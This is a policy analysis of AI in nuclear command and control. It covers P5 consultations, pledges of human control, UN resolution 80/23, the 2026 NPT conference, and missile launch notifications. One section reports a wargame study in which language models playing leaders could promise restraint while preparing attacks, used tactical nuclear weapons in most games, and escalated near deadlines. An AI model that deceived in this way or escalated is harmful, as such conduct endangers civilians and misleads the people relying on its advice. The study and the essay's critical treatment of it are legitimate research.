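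A year after his hopeful article, Countryman had largely given up on quick results. He called the recent consultations infrequent and less substantive, with almost no visible outcomes, in the American chapter of *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a collection by Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues (2026). He doubted that the five could even repeat the sentence from 2022 without obscuring it with explanations.

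### The British and French chairs

Britain took the chair in September 2025 and held two meetings by the end of that year. Its report to the NPT conference lists their subjects as nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce that risk. Britain also supported a network of young experts from the five countries. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, David Riley, described the government's priorities to members of Parliament. According to the summary in *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control, 2026), these priorities included a stronger dialogue among the five on strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which no nuclear power feels pressed to strike first. AI does not appear in the report's list of meeting subjects or in the summary's list of priorities.

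France took over the chair in the summer. In April, its foreign minister had named five priorities for the role: measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, the entry into force of the nuclear test ban treaty, talks on strategic stability, and better national reports on nuclear policy. He did not mention AI. It could fit under the first priority without a new agenda item, but the officials meet a few times a year and would also have four older subjects to cover.

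The latest known meeting took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that diplomats confirmed the meeting anonymously and that none of the five governments has described what happened there. AI may have come up, but events that week showed how quickly other disputes can crowd it out. On 8 October, an American assistant secretary of state accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests at a public event, in a presentation that several diplomats called confrontational. France, Britain and the United States had earlier proposed that the five hold talks on how to monitor such tests.

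The most prominent reported talks on AI and nuclear weapons took place outside the P5 process. Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals a week before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Leaders can make such a commitment faster than five delegations of experts can, but someone would still have to work out what it meant in practice. The P5 process has the specialists to do that, and it also includes Britain and France.

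### Proposals for adding AI

Shah wanted Britain to use its time as chair to get the five states to include technologists in their delegations and to study AI together over the next NPT review cycle, perhaps in a dedicated working group. The group would develop a shared account of how AI changes crises and set common minimum standards, including one for meaningful human control. The standards don't fit well with his general advice for P5 work on risk, which is to describe problems before prescribing remedies. All five governments would also have to agree on every word of them, in a forum that now rarely produces a joint text. The study looks feasible within a few years, but the standards do not, unless each state declares its own.

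The European Leadership Network, the research group that also published Shah's article, had earlier made a more demanding proposal. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) asked the five nuclear powers to impose a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command systems. The US State Department supported the project. Saltini's team commissioned reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on the subject, then brought experts from all five countries to a workshop.

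Saltini proposes deciding which uses are high-risk by looking at both the model and the job it does. A model is riskier if nobody can explain its outputs, if it makes confident errors or if attackers can manipulate it. Very capable general models also bring risks of their own. Monitoring the condition of equipment has a low impact, analysing sensor data a moderate one, suggesting courses of action in a crisis a high one, and retaliating without a human decision the highest. The risk also rises as the system does more without supervision.

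Saltini presents the scheme as a first sketch. It has no rule for combining the parts into a score, so two governments could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The moratorium would also last until the models became fully interpretable. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so some of Saltini's evidence about unreliable output is out of date, but developers still can't fully explain how large models reach their answers. More important for the P5 process, a moratorium limits what states may do, so the five would have to negotiate it, and none could check whether the others were complying. The list of jobs could be more useful than the moratorium, because it would let officials discuss uses of AI without naming secret systems.

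The proposal that would require the least of governments is to add AI and nuclear weapons to the official P5 agenda, "initially at the working level". The five governments would explain how AI might change their doctrines, compare their understanding of technical terms and share good practice from national safety reviews. The proposal comes from a series of Track 2 (non-governmental) roundtables that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and another think tank ran from 2022 to 2024, mostly in Geneva. Experts from the five countries discussed it in December 2023. The organisers also consulted the five governments' disarmament ambassadors, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024).

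A year later the suggestions were more specific. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the five could extend their glossary to AI, assign the subject to a recently created experts' track, and hold regular meetings of senior military leaders and diplomats. The organisers wrote these summaries themselves and did not present them as a consensus. Some of the ideas had little chance with governments, such as keeping neural networks, the basis of nearly all modern AI, out of military systems altogether. Saltini had found that all five states wanted AI for early warning and decision support.

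A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues, by contrast, that the work should start outside nuclear forums, because bringing AI into them would make it harder both to reduce the risks of AI and to settle older nuclear disputes. The researcher proposes that governments create separate talks on AI, modelled on the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, and pass the results to the P5 process afterwards. Separate talks could attract more technical experts, but the most important facts here concern nuclear command, and the officials who guard them are unlikely to share them more freely in a larger and newer group. The Geneva experts also doubted that AI in nuclear command could be discussed separately from cyber attacks and threats to satellites. A small working group under the P5 process would keep some of the focus the Carnegie researcher wants, while leaving the subject with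 people who understand nuclear issues.

### Getting five governments to start

At an online meeting in June 2024, the Geneva experts discussed why the five had avoided the subject. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) lists confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and even denial that it carried any risk. Confidentiality and competition still apply, but it is much harder to claim the technology is immature now that American forces have used AI in a war.

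Russia is probably the hardest to persuade. Shah reports that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, has resisted new risk-reduction measures, although both had recently become willing to discuss particular kinds. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the chapter on Russia in the collection by Dall’Arche and colleagues, expects Russia to keep arguing that disarmament cannot be separated from the wider military and political situation. It could treat AI the same way and refuse to discuss software unless the others also discussed, say, missile defence. A group that only compared terms and practices would give Russia less to bargain over than one that drafted standards. Russia does have a reason to keep the forum going, because its nuclear officials have few other meetings with Western governments.

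China's position is more promising than its secrecy suggests. Tianjiao Jiang, who wrote the Chinese chapter in the same collection, puts AI outside the scope of the NPT but says that it deeply affects nuclear risk and that China supports international rules for its military use. China also likes the P5 process. Countryman complains that China treats it as an adequate substitute for direct security talks with Washington, which China resists. This preference makes China more likely to join a P5 working group than a bilateral one. The drawback for the United States is that China could cite the group whenever it declined direct talks.

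Since 2022, Western governments have broadly followed a policy of "no business as usual" with Russia, which Shah says made Britain cautious about widening the P5 agenda or sending more senior people. A working group on AI would widen the agenda but wouldn't require more senior people, so only the first concern would apply. Countryman wanted Britain to invite deputy ministers again before its term ended, but lower-ranking officials would probably be better for a first round on AI because they know more about the systems and attract less publicity. However, they can't decide alone what to declassify, and each would need instructions from someone senior before saying anything new.

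The choice of delegates also matters, because a diplomat who has covered disarmament for twenty years may not know how an AI model fails, and an engineer may not know what a change in alert status would signal to a rival. A workable delegation might have a diplomat, an officer from the nuclear forces and a technical specialist with a security clearance. The June 2024 summary called the P5 process the obvious place for the talks, but stressed that the five states would have to send the right people.

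### One cycle of work

NPT review conferences normally take place every five years. The one in May 2026 ended without an agreed document. A group that began in 2027 would have until the next conference, in about 2031, to produce something. If it met twice a year, it would have about eight meetings, enough for a modest programme, which could run as follows.

The group would start with shared terms, since they reveal no secrets and the five have written a glossary before. "Human in the loop" needs attention first. Saltini found that all five states accept the idea but that nobody knows how far they mean the same thing by it. One government might count an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation, while another might require that the officer have time and independent information to refuse. The OSCE's 57 members never agreed on a glossary of cyber terms, but agreement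 should be easier among five states. Where the five could not agree, they could print their national definitions side by side, which would be more informative than a vague compromise. Official translations would also help, and Shah has already asked the five to translate their doctrinal documents into one another's languages.

National presentations would come next. Each delegation could go through Saltini's list of jobs and explain whether its rules allow AI in each one, who approves a system and how testers look for failures. P5 states have volunteered information like this before. In 2012 US officials briefed the other four on American work at the Nevada site, and in 2013 the Russians and Americans jointly explained how New START was working.

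Secrecy is the main obstacle at this stage. No government will disclose which of its sensors rely on AI, because an enemy could use that information to fool them. Rules for approval and testing are less sensitive, and so are the results of fail-safe reviews, in which a state checks its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. Countryman would like all five states to carry out these reviews in the same way and publish the results. Saltini suggests a joint laboratory in which the five would test one another's AI for weaknesses. That seems unrealistic, at least for nuclear systems, because a state that found a weakness could exploit it.

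Presentations alone would repeat the fault Shah finds in the doctrine talks, where a delegation can read out a statement without learning how others understood it. For doctrine, he suggests that each state describe how it understands another's policy, and that the other then reply. The same method would suit AI well. Chinese officials might say, for example, that they read General Cotton's promise of faster decisions at US Strategic Command as preparation for a first strike. The Americans could answer that they want to give the president more time, and point to a rule or training practice that supports this, without disclosing anything about the software. Even if China did not believe them, the Americans would have learned that a phrase meant to reassure Congress had alarmed Beijing, and could change their wording.

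The exercise could correct a mistaken belief that a rival is handing decisions to machines, which was one of Shanahan's worries. It would do little where the belief is correct, because delegates from a government that had automated part of its nuclear response would either hide this or confirm the others' fears.

A table-top exercise could then test what the delegations had learned from the talks. Participants act out an invented crisis and explain their choices. In one scenario, software in country A analyzes satellite images and generates a warning that mobile missile launchers in country B are leaving their bases. B is holding a military exercise that it forgot to announce. A's leaders receive the warning in a briefing, without being told that software produced it. The players would have to decide what to ask B, which channel to use, and how long they could safely wait. A delegation might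 discover that its procedures don't require anyone to tell leaders when a warning comes from software.

Experts have already played similar games in Saltini's workshop, which included two exercises where players believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command systems or was using AI-enhanced tools. Serving officials would mainly worry that their choices might reveal real plans. Shah's solution for doctrine is to commission non-governmental experts to play the game and report to the P5. Officials would lose some of the benefit of playing themselves, but they could discuss the results without having to defend their own choices.

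India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would be missing from these consultations, although a false warning could start a nuclear war in South Asia as easily as anywhere. The P5 process can't simply admit them, because membership follows from the NPT, and many governments would see an invitation as a reward for building the bomb outside the treaty. The Geneva experts said in 2023 that the five should think about how to engage the other nuclear-armed states, but didn't suggest how. The group could publish its terms and an unclassified version of the exercise, which India and Pakistan could use without joining anything. Spreading good practice this way would help somewhat, but nobody in Washington or Moscow would learn how Indian or Pakistani commanders use AI.

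The last product would be a report to NPT members. A joint report would need consensus, which the five reached on a joint working paper about risk reduction for the 2022 conference. If one of them blocked the joint report, each could still describe its rules for AI in its own national report, as Saltini recommends. Britain already reports on its nuclear policy this way, and France has promised to press for more openness in such reports.

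States without nuclear weapons have reason to want more than a report at the end. Some of them have complained from the start that the P5 process is a "cartel" that protects a nuclear monopoly, and a secret working group on AI would strengthen their case. They would also suffer in a nuclear war, and they have views on how to prevent one. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

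Complete openness would undermine the discussions, however. Countryman argues that delegates speak less frankly when preparing statements for the press, and an official is unlikely to admit in public that a warning system misread a test. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the discussions private and publish the agenda, the agreed terms and the national reports. Shah also suggests that the five invite questions from states without nuclear weapons and hold joint events with them. If those states could submit questions on AI before the national presentations, the five would find it harder to avoid awkward subjects, and other governments could see which questions went unanswered.

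## What a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons commits a state to

Four of the five P5 states have already made public pledges about AI and nuclear weapons, so a working group would have something to build on. Britain, France and the United States made one in 2022. China and the United States made a different one in 2024, and Russia joined neither. Both pledges contain the phrase "human control", but the 2024 pledge applies it only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could still let software decide whether a radar signal is a missile. The 2022 pledge also covers actions critical to informing that decision, which probably rules this out.

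### The Western paper and the Lima statement

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which they submitted that July, just before an NPT review conference. They said they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the work officers and machines do to assemble the information a leader will act on, and "executing" covers what happens after the leader gives an order. The promise is broad, but the word "critical" narrows it, and the three governments did not list the actions they had in mind. They also presented the pledge as long-standing policy, so it did not commit them to change anything.

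Governments used much the same phrase in September 2024 at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Their Blueprint for Action called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that about 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted it. China attended but did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

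Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the English version of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Washington and Beijing often publish accounts of a meeting that barely overlap, so the match suggests that officials negotiated the sentence. Both accounts also include a looser statement that the two countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

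Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). But he also said that neither government had been about to give a machine control of its weapons, and that the principle was simply a good place to start (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)).

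China declined a promise about "all actions" in September and accepted one about "the decision" in November. Why it stayed out of the Seoul text is not known, and the forum may have mattered more than the wording. The narrow pledge is the only one on nuclear AI that China shares with another nuclear power. It is also worded more weakly, since affirming a need only means agreeing that something ought to be so, while the Western three said what they would do.

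The statement led to little openness. Almost a year after Lima, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) found in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that both countries still disclosed little about what AI does in their nuclear command systems.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to make the principle universal by adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, they keep "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.

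The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine nuclear-armed states. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

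Britain, France and the United States most likely voted against the resolution because it demanded more than they had promised three years earlier. In 2022 they promised human control over critical actions and reserved the right to judge which actions were critical. The Assembly's demand applies to whole systems, including communications, where much routine work has been automatic for decades. The resolution also opens by reaffirming that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, so states could not vote for the AI safeguard without also endorsing a position on disarmament.

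The United States also had a broader objection. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted in November, Washington and Moscow opposed both the nuclear resolution and a more general one on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5 (the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A government that rejects even the general text probably doesn't want the General Assembly dealing with military AI at all. Russia's position fits a reluctance it showed again in 2026, when it hesitated over formal restrictions that might limit its military freedom of action. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly support a demand about the systems that command them. China's abstention is consistent with what it agreed to in Lima, where it had accepted human control over only one decision.

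General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. RSIS is somewhat more hopeful and sees it as a platform for continuing talks. That may be right, but the states that would have the most to contribute to such talks did not vote for the resolution.

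### The paragraph that disappeared in New York

The next attempt came at the NPT review conference of April and May 2026. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any language on AI would have had the agreement of all five recognised nuclear powers.

The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft unusually early and then revised it. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) count five versions, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. Early versions contained language on AI in nuclear command and control, but the last one, which Viet issued at midnight as the final day began, did not.

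The best account of what happened in between is by Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph and sent the comparison to diplomats. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) reports that Russia alone opposed the AI language and first pressed for wording so hedged that it would have meant nothing, before the paragraph was cut altogether. Rauf harshly criticizes all five nuclear powers, including the Western ones, so he had no obvious motive to single out Russia.

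It is less certain when the AI paragraph was cut. Rauf mentions the loss while describing the final draft, which suggests that the president cut the paragraph on the last night. But *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) does not include AI among that night's notable deletions, which it lists as nuclear sharing, the Korean peninsula and safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia power plant. Either Elbahtimy did not think the AI deletion notable or the paragraph had already been removed in an earlier revision.

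Russia also wanted fewer commitments on subjects other than AI. On 18 May, the Russian delegate asked to delete a reference to "nuclear disarmament-related commitments" and leave only obligations under the treaty itself, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). A sentence on AI would have added a commitment beyond those obligations. The objection may therefore have come less from concern about Russia's command systems than from its general approach to the document.

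If Rauf is right that Russia stood alone, the other four could accept AI language that spring, although less than six months earlier three of them had voted against resolution 80/23 and China had abstained. The principle would then be more acceptable to them than the General Assembly vote suggests, at least in a text whose wording they could negotiate line by line.

The conference failed over Iran, not AI. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision, so neither government had to block it in public. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

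One provision lost with the drafts does bear on AI. It would have required the nuclear powers to present their national reports and discuss them with the other members in person. The five had already weakened it (the last version put the discussion in a "private plenary"), but a state without nuclear weapons could still have used it to ask what "human control" meant in Moscow or Washington. The members are next scheduled to meet at a preparatory session in Vienna in 2028.

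### Shenzhen

The talks on AI in nuclear arsenals that preceded the Shenzhen summit raised hopes of something more specific. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* summarises a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use, and that Russia was the most cautious. Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that China and the United States also disagreed over format. China wanted each leader to read out a prepared statement, while the United States wanted a real discussion.

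The events of 2023 gave reason to be sceptical. Before Biden met Xi in California that November, Patrick, Magnier and Wang's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* had reported in the same newspaper that a ban covering drones and the control of nuclear warheads was coming. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted experts who doubted it. Neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding restriction, and American law arguably prevents a president from accepting one without Congress. The meeting produced talks on AI risk, and the two governments agreed the single sentence in Lima a year later.

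The outcome in Shenzhen was similar. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to supply more refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The last point contains the P5's 2022 sentence on nuclear war and the promise of a dialogue. The declaration does not mention AI. Russian reluctance could explain the omission, as it apparently did at the NPT conference, but so could the shortage of time or the dispute over format. China's foreign minister said the three would stay in contact at working level, according to The Korea Times, so officials could still return to the subject.

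Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met separately that day. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate on the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal rather than a joint position, and it concerned AI in general. Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), says that Trump proposed more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. Neither report mentions weapons in connection with AI.

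The claim of a military agreement comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who went on the trip. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" being super intelligence), and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his shorter version, that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved.

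Taken at face value, this goes further than Lima because it covers conventional war, but it is also much vaguer. Human involvement is a weaker standard than human control, since an officer who watches a screen while software selects targets is involved without being in control. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major, and a single drone strike might not qualify even though it could start a war. His first sentence even allows for military decisions that AI "makes", as long as a person takes part.

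The standing of the agreement reported after Shenzhen is also doubtful. In Lima both governments published the same sentence. After Shenzhen one American official, Bessent, described an agreement in a television interview, but the Chinese reports of the meeting contain only Xi's general remark. China might well confirm Bessent's account if asked, but until it does, there is no text for Chinese officers to follow or American diplomats to cite. The more practical result may be the dialogue on AI that Bessent has been setting up with Vice Premier He Lifeng, through which the two countries could notify each other of AI-related threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. However, economic officials would run it, and nothing suggests that it would cover nuclear forces.

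### What would count as control

None of these texts defines human control. On a minimal reading, it means that no nuclear weapon is launched unless someone with launch authority has ordered it. Every nuclear-armed government could probably accept that, because none wants a machine to start a war on its behalf.

On a more demanding reading, the pledge also requires that the person could sensibly have refused. For that, the person needs time to think, some information that did not come through the same software, and an understanding of what the software's conclusion rests on. The procedure must also let a refusal stop the process. In the 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape, for example, human approval would have added very little protection if the people in the chain had no way to find out that the data were wrong.

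The two readings lead to the same conclusion about a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they differ on software that does less than that. Armed forces want to use AI for these lesser tasks.

Early-warning satellites and radars produce far more signals than anyone can read, so software discards most of them as noise and passes on the rest. These systems have worked this way for decades, and a rule against all filtering would immediately put every nuclear power in breach. The problem starts when a trained model takes over from people the job of judging whether the remaining signals show an attack.

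When Stanislav Petrov rejected the Soviet alarm of 1983, he was judging whether an attack was under way. He had no authority to launch anything, but what he told his superiors influenced the outcome. Under the Lima wording, a government could replace every officer in Petrov's position with a model and still keep its promise, since the president or general secretary would still make "the decision". The Western wording of 2022 gives much better protection because it covers actions critical to informing a decision, and judging whether an attack is under way is surely one of them. But the three governments promised only control "and involvement", and a tired officer forwarding the model's output might be enough to meet that promise.

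**Ranking options.** Suppose a decision-support system gives a president three possible responses to an attack, ranked by expected success. The president picks one, which satisfies the minimal reading, but the software has determined which options the president saw. Waiting an hour for better information may be missing from the list because nobody trained the system to score it. The designers of the old paper war plans shaped leaders' choices in the same way, and nobody said that they controlled the weapons. But a president's advisers could ask a planner why an option was missing. If they ask a large model, they may get a fluent answer that has little to do with how it produced the list.

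Pledges of human control cover decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they hardly apply to a model that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Such a model takes no part in those decisions and may serve only conventional forces, but it could affect stability more than any software in a command bunker. Human control would not help much, because the danger comes from one side knowing where the other's launchers are. The launchers would be just as exposed if an analyst checked every image by hand.

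Once a leader has ordered a nuclear strike, the order has to reach crews who may be under attack, over networks that may be failing. Software that finds a working route for the message seems low-risk and might prevent dangerous confusion. The risk is greater if the software can also change the message, for instance by assigning a new target to a surviving missile when another has been destroyed. The Lima pledge does not apply to transmission, because the decision has already been made. The 2022 paper applies because it includes the word "executing", and resolution 80/23 applies because it names communications.

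Orders given in advance are even harder to judge against the pledge. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to transmit a retaliatory order even if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and a few officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and they lost contact with the high command. If a government replaced those officers with software, it could argue that a human had still made the decision hours earlier by switching the system on. That argument is defensible on the minimal reading of the pledge but fails on the demanding one, because nobody could refuse to launch once the facts were known.

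The table shows how much human control each text requires in the four cases. The entries are interpretations, and a government could dispute several of them.

| Use of software | Western paper, 2022 | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Trump–Xi, 2026 (Bessent's account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters warning data | Yes, if "critical" | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Ranks options for a leader | Yes, if "critical" | Only over the final choice | Yes, inside nuclear command systems | Some human involvement |
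| Finds mobile launchers | Probably not | No | Only if it feeds nuclear command | Only over a major attack that follows |
| Transmits an order already given | Yes, if "critical" | No | Yes | Probably not |

The Lima statement, the only one of the four that China and the United States have both published, covers little besides the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It is still useful because it rules out a fully automatic launch, and a government planning one would have to break its own president's promise. But it does not address the errors that have come closest to causing a nuclear war, which occurred in warning systems. Extending its wording to cover "informing" the decision would do more good than repeating the statement at another summit.

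### Taking advice from a language model

The pledges leave states free to take advice from AI, and how much that matters depends on how good the advice is. *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, examines one part of this question. Payne had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in invented crises. The models played 21 games against one another, for a total of 329 turns.

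On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing to attack. Actions ranged from surrender, through diplomatic and conventional moves, to full-scale nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, as might happen in a real war.

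At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on cities and strategic forces were rare. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing. At most, models reduced the level of violence for a while. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

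The 95 per cent figure describes 21 games built on one design and is not a forecast. Payne tested three models, which their developers have since replaced, and different instructions could have produced calmer play. Nobody would die in these games, and the models may have treated them as contests to win. Human players did not go through the same scenarios, so it is unknown how much worse the models were than people. Most importantly, the models acted as leaders, whereas a president can ignore a model that only gives advice.

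The deadline result is still worrying for anyone who would use such a model to rank options. A defence ministry might test the model in long exercises, find it cautious and approve it. In a real alert, the leader would have only minutes, and the same model might then rank a first strike highest. All the pledges would permit this as long as a person made the choice. A demanding version of human control would at least require that testers try the model under the time pressure a leader would face, and that the leader know the results.

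### A ceiling on the probability of accidental launch

Some analysts think the argument about humans and machines focuses on the wrong question, because a person can make a fatal mistake and good software might prevent one. In a December 2024 War on the Rocks article, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Alice Saltini (who had earlier proposed a moratorium on high-risk models) and Yanliang Pan suggested a different standard, taken from the regulation of civil nuclear power. States would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, and each would have to design its command system, people and software together, to stay below it.

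One advantage of a standard based on risk is that nobody would need to define "human control", or decide whether an officer with ten seconds to approve a recommendation exercises any. A government could use AI where it lowered the risk, but would have to remove any AI that raised it. The standard would also cover older equipment, such as the computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

The objection is that nobody can measure the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. American regulators want the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below about one in 10,000 for each year of operation. They can work with such a number because the world's reactors have together run for many thousands of reactor-years, with a handful of meltdowns to learn from. But there has never been an accidental nuclear launch. If an event has not happened in *n* years, and the risk has been constant,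 one can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly probability is below roughly 3/*n*. Nuclear missiles have stood ready for some 65 years, which gives an upper limit of nearly 5 per cent a year. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an accident.

Engineers get round a lack of accidents by breaking the accident into steps and estimating each one. In a very simple version:

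yearly risk of accidental launch = serious false warnings per year × chance that a leader acts on one

If a serious false warning occurs once every 20 years, and there is a one-in-500 chance that the leader believes it and fires, the risk of a mistaken launch is one in 10,000 a year. A military could count its false warnings, though it would keep the count secret. The chance that the leader fires is close to guesswork, because no leader has ever fired on a false warning and exercises are a poor guide to how a frightened person behaves. That chance must also be far higher during a war scare than in a calm period.

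The formula shows how AI could mislead the people who install it. Better software might halve the number of false warnings. But if leaders trusted it so much that they became three times as likely to act on the remaining ones, the overall risk would rise by half, even though a test of the software alone would show an improvement. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that they are independent, and they are not if the president's advisers rely on the same model that raised the alarm.

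No state could honestly claim to keep the risk of accidental nuclear war below a fixed ceiling, and a leader would have trouble telling the public that some risk was acceptable. A government could more realistically pledge that, before putting AI into a warning or command system, it will show its own reviewers that the new arrangement, including the people who use it, makes fewer dangerous errors than the old one on the same set of recorded false alarms and simulated attacks. The result would depend on which cases the testers chose, and there have been too few real crises to supply all of them. Other governments would have to take that government's word for the result, but they could ask to see the rules of the test.

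## Missile launch notifications: the Hague Code of Conduct

Advance notice of a launch helps warning crews, and software that does part of their work, assess it more reliably. The Hague Code of Conduct gives governments a way to notify one another before launches, and its members can develop the arrangement at their annual meeting without amending a treaty. But China has never joined, and the Code doesn't cover drones or cruise missiles, where autonomy is spreading quickly.

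### How the Code works

Before a ballistic missile test or a space launch, a member sends the others a notice with the general type of rocket, the planned launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight. Every year it also outlines its missile and space policies and reports how many rockets of each type it launched the year before. It may invite foreign observers to its launch sites. Austria's foreign ministry runs the website where members post these notices and reports, and only members can read them.

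A government joins by sending the ministry a diplomatic note, and membership is free, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events* (2024). This French research institute runs the European Union's programme to promote the Code (HCoC), so it has a stake in the Code's success. Most members have no missiles and only have to file a standard form once a year. The form has helped raise the share of these states that submit a declaration from a third in 2005 to more than two-thirds some years later, according to the foundation's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025), written by a group of young researchers.

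Members meet every year, usually in Vienna, and Jordan holds the chair for 2026–27. They can amend the Code, set procedures for notices or create a way to resolve questions about one another's declarations. They decide everything by consensus of the members present, which makes agreement somewhat easier because absent members cannot block a decision. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)* gives a total of 64 delegations at the 2017 meeting, fewer than half the membership. However, Russia and the United States would almost certainly attend a meeting that was about to decide something on AI.

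### Who stays out, and how well members comply

SIPRI counted at least 27 states that had ballistic missiles in 2022. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all have missile and space programmes and have not joined the Code. India has joined, as have Iraq, Jordan, Qatar and Türkiye, the only members in the Middle East. China took part in the negotiations in 2002, but in 2010 it was the only permanent member of the Security Council to abstain when a UN committee voted on a resolution supporting the Code. Iran voted against, as it had in 2008, when it objected that governments had negotiated the Code outside the United Nations.

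Outsiders cannot easily judge compliance, because the declarations are confidential and there are no inspections. The only public figures come from Germany, which put the implementation rate for launch notices at 66.9 per cent in 2017 and 73.1 per cent in 2018, so members presumably failed to announce more than a quarter of their launches even in the better year. The United States agreed only in 2010 to give notice of most of its launches through the Code. In November 2021 Russia reportedly announced an anti-satellite missile test only a few hours beforehand, which gave other governments little time to use the information.

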